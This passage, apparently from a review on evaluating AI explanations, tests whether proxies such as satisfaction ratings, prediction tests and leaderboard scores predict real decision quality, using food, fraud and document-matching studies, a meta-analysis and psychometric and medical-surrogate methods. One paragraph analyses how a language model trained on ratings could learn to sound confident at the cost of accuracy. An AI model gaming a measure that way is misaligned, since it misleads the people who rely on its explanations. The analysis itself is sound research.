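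Under this proposal, a good explanation might make people think harder, even if they enjoy it less. It might teach users about the system's limitations, or let them try different inputs and see what happens, without describing the system's algorithm. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty recognise that an explanation's effect on learning is hard to isolate, and that people may learn false patterns if a system relies on coincidences in its data.

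The proposal is useful in practice because a researcher who has to state a learning objective must decide whether people should learn about the subject or the system. For the lending software, the objective might be for loan officers to recognise applicants who are likely to repay, or to recognise when the software is likely to be wrong. These objectives need different explanations and tests, and a single question about whether the explanation was helpful would not distinguish between them.

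But explanations that leave out the algorithm suit some purposes much better than others. A student can learn R from an explanation unrelated to how the AI produced its answer. A regulator checking whether lending software discriminates needs to learn the system's actual reasons, so someone still has to check the explanation's fidelity. An explanation that teaches sound principles of lending is no use to the regulator if the software relies on postcodes.

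## Do the proxies agree with performance on the real task?

People who read an AI's explanation usually must decide something, such as whether to approve a loan or block a payment. A proxy is useful for choosing which explanations to give them only if explanations that score well on it also lead to better decisions. To check this, researchers have to measure both proxy scores and decision quality for the same explanations, and few have done so.

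### Predicting the AI and deciding with its help

Buçinca and colleagues made this comparison with their simulated AI that judged how fatty a plate of food was. They ran two experiments with the same 24 photographs. In the prediction task, participants saw a photograph, the food's true fat content and the AI's explanation, and predicted whether the AI would say that fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. In the decision task, participants saw the AI's recommendation and explanation but not the fat content, and decided for themselves whether fat made up at least that percentage.

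Each person who saw explanations got example photographs of similar plates for half the questions and ingredient lists for the other half. To use a list, they had to apply general rules, such as that bacon is fatty. The AI was right 75% of the time and made three errors with each kind of explanation. The analysis covered 183 people in the prediction task and 102 in the decision task. In the decision task, 65 people saw explanations, 19 saw only recommendations and 18 had no AI.

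| Measure | Example photographs | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Prediction task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Prediction task: correct when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Decision task: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

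People preferred the examples when predicting and the ingredient lists when deciding, but in the decision task they caught more of the AI's errors with the examples. In one case the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error anyone could see by comparing the photographs. A researcher would have rated the two kinds of explanation equally good from the prediction scores alone, or chosen the ingredient lists, which let more errors through, from preferences in the decision task.

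The proxies did agree with the decision results in some ways. Weighted by how often the AI was right, overall decision accuracy was about 74% with examples and 73% with ingredient lists, so the equal prediction scores matched overall accuracy and missed only the difference on the AI's errors. In the prediction task, people also preferred the examples, which turned out to be better at exposing errors. Ratings and performance both favoured explanations over none. People who saw explanations reported more trust, found the AI more helpful and answered 74% of questions correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw only recommendations.

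The prediction task was also a weak test of prediction. Participants knew the true fat content, so someone who ignored the explanations and always expected the AI to be right would have scored 75%, well above the actual average of 64%. The study had no group without explanations, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped or hindered prediction. A prediction test with a proper baseline might have matched decision performance more closely.

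The experiments were also limited to one topic, used a simulated AI and gave each person only three errors with each kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and found the same significant differences, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But this doesn't show that the result would hold for other topics or real systems.

### Mental effort

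Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to how hard people had to think. People tend to avoid mental effort, but having to predict what the AI will do makes them study the explanation. Participants in the prediction task rated the ingredient lists as more demanding than the examples (2.94 versus 2.79 out of 5) and preferred the examples.

In the decision task, people could accept the recommendation without checking the reason. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that many did so when the reason was an ingredient list. People may also have thought the AI was more competent because its lists took more thought to follow. This would explain why they preferred the lists and missed more errors with them.

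The researchers then watched 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, which resembles the results of the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues think that having to talk made people study the explanations more closely. If so, thinking aloud changes the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. But these participants also differed from the online workers in the main experiments. They agreed with the AI's errors more often when they saw examples, which is the opposite of the main result.

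The evidence for the mental-effort account is indirect. The difference in rated effort was small, and the researchers did not ask about effort in the decision task. Example photographs may also simply make some errors easier to see. Gajos and Mamykina's later experiments on nutrition support the account better, because people learned more from an explanation when it came without a recommendation they could accept. If the account is right, a prediction test measures how much an explanation can help someone who pays attention to it, which probably overstates its value to a busy person who already has the AI's answer.

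### Fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three fraud analysts, professionals whose mistakes cost money, rather than on online workers judging food. The study used real online purchases and a fraud model already in use. The analysts first saw only the details of each purchase, then the details with the model's risk score, and finally both with an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

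Analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the purchase details. Adding the risk score made them faster but less accurate, and all three kinds of explanation recovered some of the lost accuracy. The explanations therefore looked useful for a company that was going to show its analysts a score anyway. The analysts liked LIME's explanations least, probably because they varied little from one purchase to the next.

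The experiment had simplified the job in several ways. Half the purchases were fraudulent, far more than analysts normally see. Analysts could only approve or decline a purchase, while at work they could also pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague. The accuracy score also weighted every mistake equally, however much it cost the shop.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the study with the same three analysts and new purchases. They restored the actual fraud rate of 15% and the option to pass cases on, and used 500 purchases in each condition instead of 200 or 300. They also added two controls: explanations that named random features, and explanations that named irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

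Their main measure was the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lost:

dollar regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue if every decision were right

Under the study's assumptions, blocking a genuine $100 order costs the shop $80 on average, because some customers don't come back. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, including the risk of attracting more fraud. An analyst who approved every order would be right about 85% of the time but would lose the shop a lot of money.

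| What analysts saw | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 |
| Details, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 |
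| Details, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 |

None of the three explanation methods significantly changed regret or accuracy compared with the score alone, whereas the earlier study had found a benefit. SHAP and TreeInterpreter also slowed analysts by about 16 and 14 seconds per decision.

It isn't clear which change to the set-up was responsible. The new measure, regret, can't be the whole reason, since the explanations did not improve accuracy either. The choice of measure did matter for judging the risk score, which significantly raised accuracy but barely changed regret. Accuracy is itself a proxy when some mistakes are worse than others. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, although its differences from the score alone were not significant.

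The study could also have missed real effects. With a fraud rate of 15%, each condition had only about 75 fraudulent purchases. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and 38 to 41% with the three explanation methods, and even this gap was not statistically significant. The conditions came in a fixed order, with SHAP first among the explanations and the controls, random and irrelevant features, last. Some of the delay with SHAP may have come from its novelty, and analysts had time to learn to ignore unhelpful explanations before they reached the controls.

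The share of decisions that analysts felt sure about was over 10 percentage points higher with explanations from the three methods than with the score alone. They were less confident with random or irrelevant features, and rated the available information much lower than when they had no explanation. Unlike many participants in the placebo experiments with chess and pensions, these experts noticed when an explanation was useless. But their decisions were about as good with useless explanations as with real ones, so the ratings reflected a difference in content that did not affect their performance.

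Tests that used a model in place of the analysts came closer to the human result. Chen and Talwalkar, who worked on several of these studies, report that artificial learners trained on the fraud data supported the negative finding. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), which used the same fraud task, found that TreeInterpreter and SHAP were more useful than LIME to a learner that did not see the purchase details. LIME was also slightly worse at matching the features that analysts considered important for fraud. These results put LIME last, as regret did, but with three methods, two rankings will agree on the worst one a third of the time by chance.

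### Matching papers to reviewers

Conference organisers have to find reviewers who know the subject of each submitted paper. Software can rank candidates by how similar their own papers are to the submission, but a person usually makes the final choice. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, studied whether highlighting parts of the candidates' documents would help that person. Organisers are hard to recruit, so 271 online workers did a similar task instead. Each question showed a summary and three news articles with similarity scores, and participants had limited time to choose the article that the summary described.

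On easy questions, the highest-scoring article was always correct. On hard questions, where all three articles covered similar events, the highest-scoring article was correct only a third of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers edited some summaries so that only one article fitted.

A control group saw only the scores. Other participants also saw one of four kinds of highlighting. SHAP marked the words that had most affected the score, and a summarising program called BERTSum marked each article's key sentences. The other two methods, which the researchers designed for this task, marked sentences or phrases that resembled details in the summary.

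SHAP highlights made people less accurate than the control group, and BERTSum highlights made them both slower and less accurate. The two task-specific methods made people faster and more accurate. A large majority in every group shown highlights considered them helpful, so the ratings were right about the task-specific methods but wrong about SHAP and BERTSum.

SHAP's failure is easier to understand on the hard questions, where the similarity score it explains was no better than a guess. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of that score would not have shown which article was right. The task-specific highlights directed people to the details they had to compare, without explaining the model. A high fidelity score would therefore have been a poor guide to which highlights helped with this task.

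### Pooled evidence on decisions

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, can show whether these experiments are unusual. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which people chose between options and the researchers knew the right answer. It expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

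| Comparison | Participants | Effect (95% interval) | Variation beyond sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations v no help | About 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
| AI with explanations v AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means the average person with an explained AI does better than about 70% of people with no help. An effect of 0.09 means the average person with an explained AI does better than about 54% of people who have the AI alone. Most of the benefit comes from the AI's predictions. Researchers who compare an explained AI only with no AI, as one study of anaesthetists did, can't tell whether the explanations contributed anything.

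Even the pooled effect of 0.09 may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and only 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The effect was 0.11 for highlighting important features, 0.07 for showing examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, but these differences were not statistically significant.

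The variation figures in the table measure how much results differed for reasons other than chance. In the comparison with AI alone, a few unusual results caused most of the variation. When Haag removed five of them, the pooled effect was 0.10 and the variation fell from 50% to 15%. The small average is therefore probably typical of these studies, not a mixture of large benefits and large harms. Haag suggests that the remaining differences depend on how well an explanation fits the task. This agrees with the matching study, but the meta-analysis did not test it directly.

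Haag's meta-analysis does not show whether proxies agree with decision performance, because it did not examine ratings and excluded studies in which people predicted a model's output. For example, it used only the decision task with example photographs from Buçinca and colleagues' work. But its results imply that a proxy that regularly shows large benefits from explanations is probably measuring something other than better decisions.

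Proxies are also hard to check because small effects require large studies to detect. By the usual calculation, a study needs about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.09. If a small study finds that explanations raised satisfaction but did not significantly improve decisions, the proxy may have been wrong, or the study may have been too small to detect the improvement.

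Researchers often don't collect the data needed to check a proxy. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies, most of them with medically trained participants. Only 23 measured how well people did the task. Thirty-three measured understanding, and 17 of these relied only on self-reports. Half of the 41 purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer.

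The review found 85 links between the things these studies measured, such as trust and intention to use a system. Most linked one kind of opinion or feeling to another. For quantitative studies, the review counted only statistically significant correlations, so it can't show how often researchers looked for a link between a proxy and performance and found none.

### How often the proxies fail

Ratings are the only proxy with enough direct comparisons here for even a rough count. The table compares showing users some kind of explanation or highlighting with showing them only the AI's recommendation or score.

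| Task | What people reported | What happened to their decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Judging food | More trust, and a more helpful AI | More accurate |
| Detecting fraud (follow-up study) | More confidence | No significant change in quality, and slower with two methods |
| Matching documents with SHAP | Highlights were helpful | Less accurate |
| Matching documents with BERTSum | Highlights were helpful | Less accurate and slower |
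| Matching documents with task-specific highlights | Highlights were helpful | More accurate and faster |

People reacted favourably in all five cases, but their decisions improved in only two. We can't estimate the failure rate across the field from these cases, because three rows come from one experiment and researchers may be more likely to publish surprising mismatches. But the pattern fits the pooled results. If people nearly always like having explanations and explanations seldom improve decisions much, a favourable rating is weak evidence that a particular explanation will help.

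Ratings did better at separating real explanations from obviously useless ones, as in the study with fraud analysts. In the AXIS experiment, explanations with higher ratings also taught people more than the discarded ones. Both comparisons involved large differences in content. Ratings seem least reliable when people choose between two sensible explanations, as in the food study.

Among these studies, only the food experiments directly compared prediction tests with the real task, and the result was mixed. Artificial learners were a better proxy. They supported the negative result on fraud, and in the earlier tests on two other questions they identified the same best method as people did. Their results probably carried over because the learner had to answer the same question as the people in those studies. A learner trained to predict the AI's output might be no better a proxy than the food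 prediction task.

Agreement also depends on whether the AI is right. When its advice is good, people can do well by accepting it, whatever they think of the explanation. Explanations can make the most difference when the AI is wrong, and in the food experiment both prediction scores and preferences were misleading in those cases. A study by Bansal and colleagues, which Haag included, found that people accepted more of an AI's advice when it came with explanations. According to Kim and colleagues, the explanations in that study made people do worse when the AI was wrong. Researchers who report only average accuracy can miss this effect, especially if their AI seldom makes mistakes.

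### How realistic the decision task has to be

A defender of proxies could object that these "real tasks" are simplifications too, so when a proxy disagrees with one, the task may be what misleads. Nobody was going to eat the food in the photographs, and Kim and colleagues call their matching exercise a proxy for choosing reviewers. Even the fraud study used old purchases and assumed that senior analysts always reached the right answer after another ten minutes.

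This is a good reason not to apply the results directly to hospitals or banks. Kim and colleagues' highlights may not help conference organisers, who already know many of the reviewers. But the food experiments can still test the assumption behind many prediction studies, that an explanation which helps people predict an AI will help them equally when they use it to make decisions. Both tasks used the same photographs and AI, and nearly the same explanations, which should have made agreement easy. One clear failure under those conditions shows that the assumption is not generally safe, but not how often it is wrong.

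The fraud studies also suggest that making the task more realistic does not necessarily bring the proxies into agreement with performance. As the task moved closer to the analysts' normal work, the measured benefit of explanations disappeared, but analysts still reported more confidence when they had explanations. This is only one pair of studies with the same three people, so it doesn't establish a trend.

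More realism could also change the result in the other direction. People with more at stake might read explanations more carefully, which would make a decision task more like a prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues doubt this, because research on medical diagnosis has found that people avoid effortful thinking even when the stakes are high. Time on the job may matter more than the stakes. The fraud analysts said they normally learn from feedback on their decisions, which they did not get in the experiment. With months of feedback, they might have learned when explanations were worth reading, or stopped reading them.

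## How to test a proxy before relying on it

The surest way to test a proxy is to compare it with performance on the target task, but this takes time and skilled participants. Psychologists have easier checks that can rule out a poor measure before anyone runs such a study. Medical researchers have also explained how a measure can seem valid and still lead to the wrong treatment.

### Checks from psychological testing

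Nobody can observe anxiety directly, so psychologists infer it from test scores. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked how to defend such an inference when no single outcome fully defines the quality being measured. In their example, students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Scores also correlate at 0.45 with how tense their peers rate them, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition a less likely explanation.

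Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed testing a measure by comparing it with other measures. It should agree with a very similar measure of the same quality (reliability) and with a very different measure of the same quality (convergent validity). It should agree less with measures of other qualities (discriminant validity). Satisfaction ratings do reasonably well on reliability but much worse on convergent and discriminant validity.

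Researchers usually report reliability as Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with similar spreads and an average correlation of *c* between them, it is:

alpha = *kc* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* reports an alpha of 0.746 for the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and calls it adequate. An eight-item scale can reach that alpha with an average correlation between items of only about 0.27. Adding eight more items of the same kind would raise alpha to 0.85 without making the scale any more valid.

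The scale's original alpha of 0.86 also calls for caution. It doesn't match the average correlation of 0.71 that Hoffman and colleagues report between items, because by this formula eight such items would give an alpha of about 0.95. They report both figures straight after their survey about which items were essential, before they describe collecting any satisfaction ratings, so the 0.86 may describe how consistently people judged the items' importance.

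Alpha also reflects differences between people, but a researcher choosing an explanation needs to detect differences between explanations. If some people give every explanation a 5 on every item and others give every explanation a 2, alpha will be high but the ratings won't help the researcher choose. A better check is to have a second group rate the same explanations and see whether their average ratings rank the explanations in the same order.

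The right comparison for convergent validity depends on what the researcher claims to measure. A rating of felt understanding should agree with what people say in interviews, while a rating used as a proxy for explanation quality should agree with how well people predict the system's behavior or make decisions. Agreement with another questionnaire only weakly supports either claim, because the methods are so similar. For example, the perceived predictability scale agreed closely with another questionnaire but hardly at all with correct predictions.

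Discriminant validity is the hardest of the three to establish for ratings, because people tend to form one impression and apply it to every question. Campbell and Fiske give an example from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently reflected how much classmates liked each other more than how courteous they were.

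*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* measured six qualities of explanations with two or three rating items each. The ratings were reliable but failed a test of discriminant validity, which isn't surprising given the wording of the items. Agreeing that an explanation "made me believe the AI made the right decision" counted as trust, while agreeing that it was more convincing counted as persuasiveness.

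Hoffman and colleagues use "discriminant validity" differently, to mean that their scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Cronbach and Meehl call this a test of group differences. They describe a scale of attitudes to the church whose designers checked that churchgoers scored higher than other people. Finding no difference would have cast serious doubt on the scale, but finding one was only initial evidence that it was valid.

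To apply Campbell and Fiske's checks to a satisfaction rating, a researcher needs at least two qualities and two methods:

| Quality | Questionnaire | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Satisfaction rating | Whether people open the explanation again when they don't have to |
| Understanding | Self-rated understanding | Correct predictions of new outputs |

The satisfaction rating should correlate more strongly with reopening the explanation than with self-rated understanding. If it doesn't, the questionnaire is mostly measuring a general impression. Campbell and Fiske thought most psychological measures of their time would fail this comparison, so a questionnaire that fails can still be used, but reporting six of its ratings as six separate findings would be misleading.

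### Surrogate endpoints and Prentice's condition

A proxy can correlate with the outcome and still lead evaluators to choose the wrong explanation. Medicine has the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements used in place of outcomes such as survival. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. Patients with more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart problems, so regulators approved the drug. Later trials found that it increased deaths.

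Prentice proposed a strict requirement for avoiding such mistakes in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A test for an effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the real outcome. This essentially requires that, once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received tells us nothing more about the outcome. For a satisfaction rating and a decision task, the condition is:

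P(correct decision | rating, explanation shown) = P(correct decision | rating)

The rating must also predict correct decisions. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, sets out this second requirement. Researchers often check only this one, because a correlation is enough to test it.

In an invented example, researchers randomly assign half of a system's users to see explanations. All the users make decisions with the system's advice and rate their satisfaction with the system, and every rating happens to be a 3 or a 4.

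| Group | Users who rate 3 | Users who rate 4 | Mean rating | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 50% of users, 60% accurate | 50% of users, 70% accurate | 3.5 | 65% |
| With explanations | 10% of users, 50% accurate | 90% of users, 60% accurate | 3.9 | 59% |

In both groups, satisfied users are 10 points more accurate, so the rating predicts accuracy. Explanations also raise the mean rating, so a researcher who knew only these facts would expect them to raise accuracy too. Accuracy would reach 69% if users at each rating were as accurate as they are without explanations (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 70%), but it falls to 59%. Pooling the two groups would hide the problem, because users who rated 4 would still be more accurate than those who rated 3, by about 64% to 58%.

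Prentice's condition fails here because users who give a rating of 4 are right 70% of the time without explanations and 60% of the time with them. The explanations might have persuaded users to accept bad advice, which would please them and make them less accurate.

But comparing people who gave the same rating can't show exactly what went wrong. Suppose the explanations had only raised some users' ratings from 3 to 4 and changed nobody's decisions. Those users would still be 60% accurate, so accuracy among all users who rated 4 would fall from 70% to about 66% even though the explanations had done no harm. The overall fall from 65% to 59% is firmer evidence of harm, because random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start.

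*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that something else may affect both the surrogate and the outcome, so even a surrogate that meets Prentice's condition may not be how the treatment works. For example, careful readers might both enjoy explanations and make better decisions. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard. A small study can also appear to meet it because it has too little data to detect a violation. The condition is most useful as a warning, since a clear failure to meet it is a good reason not to use the proxy alone.

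A more practical approach is to look across many trials. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) ask whether patients who do well on a surrogate also do well on the final outcome and, separately, whether treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the final outcome. Their breast cancer examples show that the two answers can differ greatly.

| Surrogate | Final outcome | Do patients who do well on one do well on the other? | Share of variation in treatment effects explained |
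|---|---|---|---|
| No remaining cancer found at surgery | Time without relapse or similar events | Yes, with a 56% lower hazard of such an event | 3% (12 trials) |
| Time without disease after surgery | Survival | Yes, with a correlation of 0.90 | 85% (8 trials) |

A doctor could use either surrogate to judge a patient's prospects, but only the second helps much in choosing between treatments. Similarly, a correlation between users' satisfaction and their accuracy may help identify who is struggling with a system, but it doesn't show which explanation to give them. To find that out, researchers need many randomised comparisons that record both the proxy and the outcome. The five comparisons of ratings with decisions in the previous section are far too few.

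A surrogate can also stop working when treatments change. In one analysis of advanced bowel cancer, the time before the disease progressed accounted for 98% of the variation in treatments' effects on survival. In a larger analysis, done after more treatments had become available, it accounted for 46%. Likewise, a proxy validated on heatmaps may fail on written explanations from a language model.

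### Choosing the best of many explanations

Researchers often use a proxy to pick one explanation from a large pool. Even if the proxy is unbiased, the chosen explanation will usually be worse than its score suggests, because explanations that scored too high by chance are more likely to be picked.

Suppose quality and ratings are jointly normal, with a correlation of *r* across explanations, and we measure both in standard deviations from their averages. An explanation with a rating of *s* then has an expected quality of *rs*. If we choose the top-rated of *n* explanations, the expected quality is:

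expected quality of the winner = *r* × expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws

The highest-rated of 100 explanations has an expected rating about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If ratings measured quality perfectly, its expected quality would be equally far above average. If ratings correlate with quality at *r* = 0.3, its expected quality is only about 0.75 standard deviations above average, and there is roughly a one-in-five chance that it is worse than the average explanation in the pool.

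| Explanations to choose from | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 3.24 |

With 10 explanations, doubling *r* from 0.3 to 0.6 helps about as much as increasing the pool to 1,000. A research team with a weak proxy should therefore usually spend money on a better measure before writing more explanations.

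In this model, a weak proxy still helps a little, and a bigger pool never makes the result worse. Both claims assume that *r* stays the same. That is reasonable if people wrote the explanations without knowing how they would be scored, but not if the explainer can adapt to the measure, as a language model does when developers train it on ratings. If a confident tone raises ratings more easily than a better reason does, the explainer will learn to sound confident. High scores then increasingly reflect tone, so *r* falls, and it can become negative if the explainer gives up accuracy to sound more certain. A correlation measured before training therefore doesn't show how useful the proxy will be afterwards.

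### Automatic scores on a leaderboard

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) looked for this kind of decline on the public HotpotQA leaderboard. Each system answers a question from ten Wikipedia articles and explains its answer by selecting the sentences that support it. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint-F1, which measures how closely the answer and selected sentences match those that human annotators chose.

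The researchers hired 75 online workers to rate 10 real systems and 5 artificial ones, such as one that gave correct answers with random sentences. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5. A factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, put the automatic scores for answers in the same group as people's ratings of whether the answers were correct, but did not group Joint-F1 with any human rating.

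The annotators' own answers and sentences had a perfect joint-F1, but workers rated them less usable than the output of seven real systems. Workers also rated them less usable than correct answers shown with every sentence from all ten articles. This preference is strange and may be mostly noise, since only five people rated each system.

Low agreement doesn't prove that the automatic scores are at fault. Cronbach and Meehl point out that either measure could be wrong, or the idea of what they have in common could be. The ratings here are proxies too, and Schuff and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped people catch wrong answers. They also describe an earlier study in which the best of 11 automatic scores correlated at 0.39 with human ratings, while people's ratings of clarity and informativeness correlated with each other at 0.82. The second figure could mean that clear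 explanations are informative, or that a good impression of one quality raised the rating of the other, as when courteous schoolchildren seemed honest.

An automatic score could be better than the ratings researchers first used to check it. Cronbach and Meehl note that thermometers were convincing at first because their readings roughly matched how hot things felt, and that people now trust them over their own sense of heat. But people came to trust thermometers because the readings were consistent and fit a theory of heat, and overlap scores have no comparable support.

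Joint-F1's correlations with the ratings also fell over time, from moderately positive to low and sometimes negative. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim for it. That is plausible, but each point on their graph covers systems submitted within a 12-month window, and there were only 10 real systems over about three years, so no window can have held many. Correlations also shrink when the systems being compared become more alike, as they may near the top of a leaderboard, even if nobody has gamed the score.

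Their recommendations are more convincing than the evidence for Goodhart's law. They advise researchers to check automatic scores against people's behaviour as well as their ratings, to repeat the check periodically, and to report several scores without averaging them. To rank systems on several scores, they propose putting a system in the top group if no other system is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. This avoids arbitrary weights but distinguishes poorly between systems. When they applied it to the human ratings, 8 of the 15 systems reached the top group, including an artificial one that gave random answers with the correct supporting sentences.

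### Testing the parts separately

When an explanation fails to improve decisions, the algorithm may have found the wrong reasons, or the display may have presented the right ones badly. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, propose testing the algorithm and the display separately, as software engineers do with the parts of a program. Engineers test each component alone, then groups of components, then the whole program, and finally whether the program meets its users' needs.

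For the lending software, a researcher could check the algorithm without loan officers by changing an applicant's card debt and seeing whether the output moves as the explanation implies. In a separate test, the researcher could show officers a chart of reasons known to be true and ask them which one mattered most. Sokol and Vogt describe a case where the second test would have caught a problem. Decision trees are fully transparent, but people who saw a diagram of one wrongly took the feature at the top to be the most important.

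This is a sensible way to find faults, and it prevents a poor algorithm from spoiling an expensive study of a good display. Sokol and Vogt go too far when they argue that a new method for producing an established type of explanation, such as counterfactuals, needs only algorithmic checks because people have already tested the type thoroughly. Haag's meta-analysis found that counterfactual explanations didn't improve decisions, so earlier tests hardly show that they work. The argument is also hard to reconcile with their own warning that results from user studies often don't carry over to new settings. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't prescribe a workflow, so researchers still have to decide which tests to run and what counts as passing.

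### How much an ideal user could gain

A study can also find no benefit from explanations because the task left no room for improvement. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose calculating how well an ideal user could do on a task, then comparing real users with that limit. The researcher has to specify the possible actions, which unknown facts matter, a score for each combination of action and facts, and how often each situation occurs. The ideal user knows this setup, updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and always chooses the action with the highest expected score.

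In their example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy and scores 1 if it finds disease, 0 if it doesn't, and 0.5 for not ordering one. To use invented numbers, suppose scans show that half the patients have a 70% risk of disease and the other half have a 10% risk. Someone who knew only the overall risk of 40% would average 0.40 by ordering a biopsy for everyone and 0.50 by ordering none. An ideal user of the scans would order biopsies only for the high-risk patients and average (0.70 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.60.

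Real doctors might order biopsies for 80% of the high-risk patients and 20% of the low-risk ones, which scores 0.54. With explanations, they might change to 90% and 10%, which scores 0.57. Guo and colleagues define three quantities:

| Quantity | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | Ideal user with all the case information, minus ideal user who knows only the overall risk | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
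| Human-complementary value | Ideal user with all the case information, minus ideal user who sees only what people decided without explanations | 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06 |
| Behavioural value | Real users with the explanation, minus real users without it | 0.57 − 0.54 = 0.03 |

The explanations achieved half of the improvement that was still possible. Without the limit, a gain of 0.03 would be hard to interpret.

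The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that if software computes an explanation only from the case information and its own prediction, an ideal user who already has both gains nothing from it. Such an explanation can help only people who don't make full use of the information and prediction they already have. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends that developers check the theoretic value first, then the human-complementary value, and run an experiment with explanations only if both are large enough to be worth pursuing.

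Guo and colleagues applied the biopsy scoring to hospital records and chest X-rays and found a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score from knowing only the overall risk. They inferred the doctors' decisions by applying rules to radiology reports. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which would mean that the decisions contained almost no useful information, but this may be due more to the rules than to the doctors.

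Guo and colleagues reanalyzed real people's decisions from two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), but heatmaps of random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Without the random heatmaps, researchers would have credited all 10 points to the content of the explanations. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and no kind of explanation changed accuracy by more than 2 points. The framework would have predicted this, because the explanations contained little useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. However, Guo and colleagues knew the results when they ran the analysis, and the method has not yet been shown to predict results in advance.

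The calculations depend on several assumptions:

- **The task has a right answer and a known score.** If the score is uncertain, researchers can calculate the limit for a range of plausible scores and report the worst case. The method can't count benefits that nobody put in the score, such as treating applicants fairly.
- **The researcher knows how often each situation occurs.** In practice this comes from a sample. If every X-ray in the sample is unique, an "ideal" user could memorise the diagnoses and score perfectly, so Guo and colleagues group similar cases together. They then advise showing participants the grouped information too, because people who see the full X-ray might beat the supposed limit. That would be awkward in a hospital.
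- **The explanation contains nothing new.** An explanation that also stated how often the software is wrong for similar patients could help even an ideal user.
- **The data include everything the user knows.** A doctor may notice that a patient looks ill. Guo and colleagues suggest adding people's own decisions to the ideal user's information to see whether the limit rises.

The framework is therefore easiest to apply to simple, repeated decisions with recorded outcomes, such as loans. It can prevent an unfair test of a proxy, though it doesn't test the proxy directly. If nobody could do much better on the task, every proxy that favours explanations will appear wrong.

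### A study plan

Suppose a lender has 12 versions of an explanation for its software's recommendations and wants to know whether a cheap prediction test can identify the best one. A reasonable plan would be:

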